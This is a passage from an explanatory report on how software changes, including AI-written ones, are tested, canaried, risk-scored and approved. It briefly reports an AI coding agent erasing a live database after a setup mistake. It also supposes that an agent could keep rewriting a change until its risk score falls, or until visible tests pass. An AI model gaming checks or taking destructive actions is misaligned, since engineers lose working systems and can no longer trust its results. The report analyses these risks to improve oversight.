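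A proof's assumptions concern the software's environment. About 4% of Bun's Rust code lies in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some safety checks to the programmer, and Bun also uses large libraries written in C and C++. A mistake in either can break the safety guarantee for the rest of the code. Other proofs assume that messages eventually arrive, that a disk keeps what a program writes to it, or that an outside service follows its documentation. OpenAI's telemetry service could have been proven to collect the right measurements and still have overloaded the control plane. A proof therefore needs a realistic description of production, just as a sandbox does. One advantage of a proof is that engineers have to write down its assumptions, so an approver can compare them with the real system.

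### Misunderstandings, combinations and people's time

None of these methods helps much if the author of a change and the author of its tests misunderstand the request in the same way. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over £50, meaning £50 after discounts, but an agent writes both the code and the tests as if the limit applied before discounts. The tests may detect every planted fault, and the agent may prove that the code matches its formula, but customers will still get the wrong price. A second model helps less than an independent check would, because models' errors are correlated. An old invoice, or a worked example from the person who set the rule, would reveal the mistake.

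StrongDM keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot tune their work to them. It also measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy a user. But StrongDM often relies on an AI model to judge this, and the judge may share any misunderstanding the coding agents have.

Even if AI lets developers run many more tests, they still can't try everything. Each on/off setting doubles the number of combinations, so ten times as many tests can cover every combination of only about three more settings. It is better to choose tests carefully. For a program with 20 on/off settings, eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair, which catches faults that depend on two settings. But a fault that appears only when ten settings have particular values will show up in about one random test in 1,000, and less often if it also requires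 a certain order of events.

As AI finds more possible faults, people may run out of time to deal with them. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a week and gets a warning on 7.9% of them, as Meta did for its high-risk changes. At five minutes each, engineers would need about 66 hours to read the 790 warnings. Becker and colleagues used automatic filters to cut the reviewing work by about 70%. A similar cut here would leave 237 warnings, which would take about 20 hours to read. If one in five of those is real and takes four hours to repair, the repairs would take another 190 hours. If a team releases a change before anyone reads the warning about it, any fault the sandbox found is released too.

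AI can write repairs too, but engineers also have to review them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that repaired code after a test failed. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of its proposed repairs and merged 25.5% of all those proposed. A common complaint was that reviewers who knew the code well enough were hard to find. Newer models would probably write better repairs, but that would not increase the number of expert reviewers.

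A company with limited time to deal with findings therefore gains most from methods that suit the faults it fears. For the Microsoft 365 defect, it could have compared the test machines and traffic with production, then run a heavy load test on one of the newest gateway servers. This would have required a few hours on that server and machines to generate the traffic, and it would probably have exposed the lock contention, whereas thousands of AI-written unit tests would probably have found nothing.

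## Deciding what to approve and how far to release it

A sandbox pass can justify releasing a change to a small group of users, even when it doesn't justify releasing it to everyone. Real traffic from the small release then provides evidence that the sandbox could not. At each step, the approver weighs the harm that the release might do against what would be lost by waiting.

### Expected loss and the cost of waiting

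The average harm from a step is its expected loss:

expected loss = remaining risk × harm per hour × hours until stopped

The remaining risk is the chance that the change is harmful, given the checks it has passed. Harm per hour depends mostly on how many users the release step reaches. The hours until the harm stops include the time to notice the problem, trace it to this change and undo it.

Another check or a smaller initial release is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, including the cost of the delay. Expected loss is proportional to both the chance that a change is harmful and how long it runs before someone stops it. Stopping a bad change in 15 minutes instead of three hours therefore helps as much as making harmful changes 12 times rarer, and it may be much easier.

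Suppose three changes at the online shop have passed staging, and each has a remaining risk of 1%. The money figures are invented.

The first change gives the order-history page a new layout, behind a feature flag. If the layout confuses people, it costs the shop £200 an hour, and someone will turn it off within two hours. With a 1% chance of that happening, the expected loss is 1% × £200 × 2 = £4. Ten minutes of an engineer's time costs more than that, so the shop should release the layout to everyone unless its pipeline runs a canary automatically.

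The second change is to a traffic limit that every server reads. A wrong value would stop all sales for about three hours, at a loss of £40,000 an hour. The expected loss is £1,200. A one-hour canary on 1% of the servers risks at most another £4. If it catches 80% of harmful settings, the expected loss from the full release falls to £240, so the canary saves about £950. That is well worth an hour's delay for a routine setting, but not if the new limit would stop an attack that costs the shop £5,000 an hour. Even then, a five-minute canary would be worthwhile if it caught more than 35% of harmful settings, because the delay would cost only about £420.

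In the third change, an AI agent proposes to delete an old database table that it believes is unused. Stopping the deletion after an hour would not restore the data, so the approver should replace the last two terms with the total cost of losing it.

| Change, each with a 1% remaining risk | Harm if it goes wrong | Expected loss | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page layout | £400 | £4 | Release to everyone |
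| Global traffic limit | £120,000 | £1,200 | Canary, unless the delay is very costly |
| Deletion, with a tested backup | £200,000 | £2,000 | Block access to the table first |
| Deletion, with no backup | £3 million | £30,000 | Make a backup and test it, then block access |

A canary is little use for the deletion, because the first rows deleted are lost. But the shop can block access to the table for a month and keep the data. If a program needs the table, it will fail and an engineer can restore access in 15 minutes, so the expected loss from this step is at most £100. Storing the table for another month might cost £20. A month is too short if the only program that needs the table produces the annual accounts.

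Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a real deletion that happened while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the automation treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the database with help from AWS, and wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

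The inputs to the formula are usually guesses, so an approver can try the highest and lowest plausible values. If the remaining risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%, the layout's expected loss is still under £8, and the approver needs no better estimate. Expected loss treats a certain loss of £30 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £3 million as equal. A company that could not survive the larger loss should give it extra weight, and so should one whose failure would mainly hurt other people.

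### What a canary can detect

If a fault affects a share p of requests, a canary release must handle about 3/p requests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once (the rule of three). For a fault that affects one request in a million, that is about three million requests.

How long that takes depends on the size of the canary. For a service that handles 1,000 requests a second:

| Requests affected | Canary requests needed | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at 10% of traffic |
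|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 hours | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.5 days | 8 hours |

Finding a rare fault takes about the same number of requests whatever the canary's size, so a larger canary finds it sooner without harming more people first. For a fault that breaks every request, a small canary is much better. At 1,000 requests a second, if the alarm takes ten minutes to stop the release, 6,000 requests fail with a 1% canary and 60,000 with a 10% one. It therefore makes sense to start small, to limit the harm from severe faults, and then expand to find rare ones. paddo reports that the hosting company Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, for six hours each. At the same request rate, about 19 million requests would reach the new version over that day, enough for a one-in-a-million fault to appear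 about 19 times.

But the fault also has to stand out from ordinary errors. If one request in 10,000 fails anyway, three million requests will contain about 300 failures. Chance alone often moves that number up or down by 17 or more, so three extra failures would be hard to notice. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, the canary would need about 900 million requests to have even odds of detecting the fault from the total, which would take 104 days at 10% of traffic. Sorting errors by type helps a lot. If the fault produces a message that the old version never produces, a single occurrence may be enough to detect it.

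Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* limits the first stage to finding obvious harm. Its examples of problems detectable at 1% of traffic are a fivefold rise in crashes and an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. It leaves subtler comparisons to later stages.

Adding more measurements helps only up to a point, and New Relic warns that they can also bring false signals. If a canary has 20 independent checks and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 64% of harmless changes will set off at least one. Engineers who see that many false alarms will start to override them. More measurements of error rates also won't reveal that a change charges customers the wrong price if their payments still go through.

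Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is a large share for one method, since many incidents don't start with a release, but the company estimated the figure rather than measuring it in a trial.

### Faults that a canary misses

An ordinary canary would not have caught several of the earlier outages. Google's quota check crashed only on a kind of policy that did not exist during the rollout, so no amount of live traffic would have run the faulty code.

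Other faults appear only under full load. Keleher, in *You’re already running canary servers*, found that database queries that cause no trouble when 1% of servers send them can cause serious problems when all servers do. Similarly, OpenAI's telemetry service would have added only about 1% of its eventual load if it had run on 1% of a cluster's machines. Engineers can still get a warning by measuring the added load on the shared system and scaling it up to the full release. If 20 machines out of 2,000 add load equal to 3% of the control plane's capacity, all 2,000 would add 300%.

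A canary can catch a delayed effect only if it runs longer than the delay. A one-hour canary would have outlasted OpenAI's temporary directory copies, which took 20 minutes to expire, and a longer health check might have caught the crashes at Azure Front Door. Microsoft's gateway defect stayed hidden for three months, which is longer than any practical canary.

A canary can also do harm far beyond its share of traffic. If one server out of 100 runs a new version that writes corrupt records to a shared database, customers on the other 99 servers will read them. When estimating how much harm a release could do, the approver should consider what the new version can change as well as how many requests it receives.

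### How Cloudflare, Stripe and Anthropic release changes

Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone to release configuration gradually, as part of its Code Orange programme, completed in 2026. Teams can use it for a data file or a single setting. Previously, each team had to build its own gradual release system, and many did not.

The company also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. For Workers, its service for running customers' programs, it releases new versions to free customers first and to the most critical groups last and more slowly. It still made more than 50 deployments in one week this way. This order limits the expected loss, but free customers may have less traffic and use fewer features than large companies, so a successful release to them is weaker evidence about the faults that would hurt those companies.

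Cloudflare also reduced the damage a bad file can do if it gets through. If a program can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last good one. The company expects that the faulty bot-detection file from November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Nobody can test that claim on the original outage, but engineers can test the simple mechanism behind it with any oversized file.

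The release system at Stripe, a payments company, rejects many changes after they are deployed. paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%), while reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe has not said how many rollbacks were false alarms. If only a tenth were justified, the system stopped about 110 harmful releases, or about 1.8% of deployments. If nearly all were justified, the checks before deployment missed many harmful changes. In both cases, Stripe could tolerate many failed releases because it could reverse them quickly.

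Some faults appear only as a slow decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, explains three changes that made its programming agent worse for some users. One deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. This second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic released it on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

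The third change was an instruction to the model to write shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After release, a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The company promised "soak periods" (longer trials before wider release), broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version released to the public.

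Gradual release would help less with these faults than with crashes. As paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the only signal is complaints that arrive three weeks later. Anthropic's longer trials and broader tests address this delay better than a small canary release would.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

A company can instead ask a more senior person to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon reportedly chose to do so in March 2026, after its shopping site and app had several outages. Amazon blamed a software deployment for one of them, in which customers could not check out or see prices.

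In *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), Ars Technica carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, described a reported email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon. Under Amazon's new rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

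Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake affect more than it should have. It also said reports of new approval requirements were false.

Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing admission. The public evidence doesn't show that the sign-off rule ever took effect, although Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents additional senior review as Amazon's response.

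If Amazon's account is right, the rule might have missed the incident that involved AI. The AI tool gave advice and an engineer acted on it, so the engineer might not have labelled the change "AI-assisted". A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but limiting how far one mistake could spread would have helped no matter who made it.

### Whether human approval catches harmful changes

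The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, examined over a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. Many of the firms had a change advisory board, a group that approves important changes before release. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that the boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer (2021) adds that in some firms the board had not rejected any. The FCA doubted that the boards provided much assurance, and suggested that some of them served more to coordinate changes.

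A board can approve nearly all changes and still be useful, because most changes are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 major changes are harmful. An excellent board might reject 40 of the harmful changes and nothing else, so it would approve 96% of all changes. A board that rejected 80 changes at random would approve 92%, but it would stop only about four harmful ones.

The incident rates are more informative. Pinsent Masons reports rates of 1.6% for all changes, 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes. Major changes had a higher rate despite the boards, but they were more complex, so the boards may have prevented even worse results. Emergency changes had a slightly lower rate than average, even though they leave less time for approval. The FCA speculated that people were more alert to the risks in an emergency, or that an incident was already open, in which case further problems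 might not have counted as a new one.

*What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes a stronger result from the 2018 book *Accelerate*. Companies that required approval from an outside body, such as a board, released changes more slowly, but their changes failed no less often. Johnston's employer, Kosli, sells software that automates change controls, but the finding comes from separate research. The finding is a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may be more likely to set up boards, which would hide some of the boards' benefit. It also concerns approval by outsiders, not review by a colleague who knows the code.

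Meta has tested an additional reviewer of that second kind. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of more than 15,000 code changes, which studied the 5% that a model rated riskiest. Half of the experiment used the normal process. In the other half, the code's author saw a warning, and the system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. The author could override the warning by giving a reason, or clear it with that reviewer's approval or a plan for safe rollback.

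With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The number of formal rejections did not change significantly. An approval board may likewise have an effect beyond the proposals it rejects, because people improve or withdraw weak ones. The average time to process a change rose by only 0.45%. However, the trial did not measure incidents, and authors may have learned how to get lower risk scores from the model without making their changes safer.

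### Automated risk scores

A company can use a risk score to decide which changes reviewers should spend their limited time on. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on Meta's past changes to predict which new ones would cause a severe incident. Meta has since used its Diff Risk Score to relax code freezes, periods when it previously blocked most changes. During one partner event in 2024, Meta merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, and reported minimal impact on production.

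*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current score can catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The score flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of the 20, so the risk is 1.2% among flagged changes and 0.09% among the rest. Flagged changes are more than 13 times as risky, so reviewing them is a good use of an expert's time. But the other 9,000 still contain eight harmful changes, and setting aside the flagged ones lowers the risk only from 0.2% to 0.09%.

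Amazon's video service has a model that appears more accurate. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to freezing all releases during live events such as football matches. The model flagged 79% of the harmful changes (its recall), and 93% of its warnings were right (its precision). In the paper's data, 149 of 2,980 changes (5%) had caused incidents. At those rates, the model would flag about 126 changes, 117 of them correctly, and clear the other 2,854, of which 32 were harmful. A cleared change would therefore have about a 1.1% risk of being harmful, down from 5%, which may still be too high during a match with millions of viewers.

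The complexity of the edited code predicted incidents much better than the number of edited lines, and adding the line count to a model that already used complexity did not improve its predictions. A general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught about as many harmful changes as the researchers' model when given the code and a few examples, but 84% of its warnings were false. Newer language models may do better. The researchers have not yet tried their model during live events. Their test also mixed changes from different dates, so the model could be trained on incidents that happened after the changes it was tested on.

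Meta goes further and lets some changes merge without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, combines fixed rules, the risk score and an AI reviewer that must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it scores among the safest 5%. Some AI-written changes qualify within the safest 50% if they come from a runbook, a set of standard instructions for one routine task such as removing unused code. Each runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts.

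RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote their report. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of this difference could come from selection, because RADAR exists to pick safe changes. The lower rates are good evidence that it picks them well, but they don't show what human reviewers would have added. The report says that experts examined all the incidents, and its wording suggests they concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none.

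Risk scores are weakest for some of the most important changes. In 2025, Meta described its risk models for configuration changes as less mature than those for code, although configuration causes a large share of its severe incidents. An AI agent that can see its risk score may also keep rewriting a change until the score falls, as it rewrites code until visible tests pass.

### What an approver should ask to see

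An AI agent can write a persuasive safety case in seconds, so an approver should ask for logs and records instead of assurances.

| Question | Useful evidence | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which production conditions were absent from the sandbox? | A comparison of machine types, traffic, data size and software versions | Choose canary machines that have the missing conditions |
| Who wrote the tests? | Results of tests the agent never saw, and a count of its failed attempts | Run independent tests before any release |
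| How new is this kind of change? | The number of similar past changes and their incidents | Use a smaller first step and a longer wait |
| What else is changing? | A list of other releases, flag switches and maintenance due during the rollout | Move one of the changes, or test them together |
| Has anyone tried the rollback? | A timed log of a successful attempt | Try it in staging first, or treat the change as irreversible |

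The answer to the first question can determine which servers run the canary. A random 1% of Microsoft's gateway servers might have included few of the newest ones, so engineers would have had to choose those deliberately.

Other changes can hide a fault as well as cause one. At Anthropic, an unrelated change to the display suppressed the forgetting bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested the public version. An approver who knows about such changes can ask for a test with each of them switched off.

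The rollback question deserves the most attention because the answer determines how many hours pass before a faulty change is stopped. A team may be able to reinstall the old program in a minute, but that program may not be able to read data the new one has written. paddo gives the example of a feature flag that switches back to code that needs a deleted database column. It is safer to add the new column first, keep both working for a while, and delete the old one last. Some actions can't be rolled back. The shop can't recall an email, and it can reverse a payment only by making another one.

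Engineers also need access to the rollback tools during an outage. Cloudflare's staff relied on the company's own network to get in, so a network failure could have locked them out. The company created alternative access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people in April 2026.

### When to approve without a person

There is a good case for approving more changes on automated evidence alone. Human approval has shown little measured effect on incidents, and it clearly delays releases. Waiting for approval also tends to collect small changes into large releases, and the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the change with the forgetting bug, along with all the relevant code, the model found the bug, which human reviewers had missed. This test covered only one bug that was already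 known, and Anthropic didn't report the number of false alarms, but the same check costs little to run on every change.

The argument for caution is that rare failures can be severe. The FCA found that changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the most severe ones. An automatic rule can also repeat a mistake quickly. Suppose a runbook has made 3,000 harmless changes. By the rule of three, its risk of causing harm is probably below 0.1% per change. But Meta allows its most trusted runbooks up to 2,000 changes a day, so that could still mean two harmful changes daily. The daily cap and the ability to suspend a runbook on a short record therefore matter as much as the record that earned its approval.

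Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. At an online shop, that would cover nearly every change, including the new page layout, and would use up the reviewers' time on changes with an expected loss of £4. That time is much better spent reviewing the deletion, because a senior engineer might remember the yearly report that needs the table, and no canary or rollback would make up for forgetting it.

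For reversible changes, a company could send a random half of the eligible changes to a reviewer and release the rest automatically, to measure how many incidents review prevents. If 0.2% of changes cause incidents without review and reviewers would catch half of those, the trial needs about 47,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that makes 10,000 changes a week could finish in five weeks, but one that makes 1,000 a month would need almost four years and would have to rely on results from larger companies.
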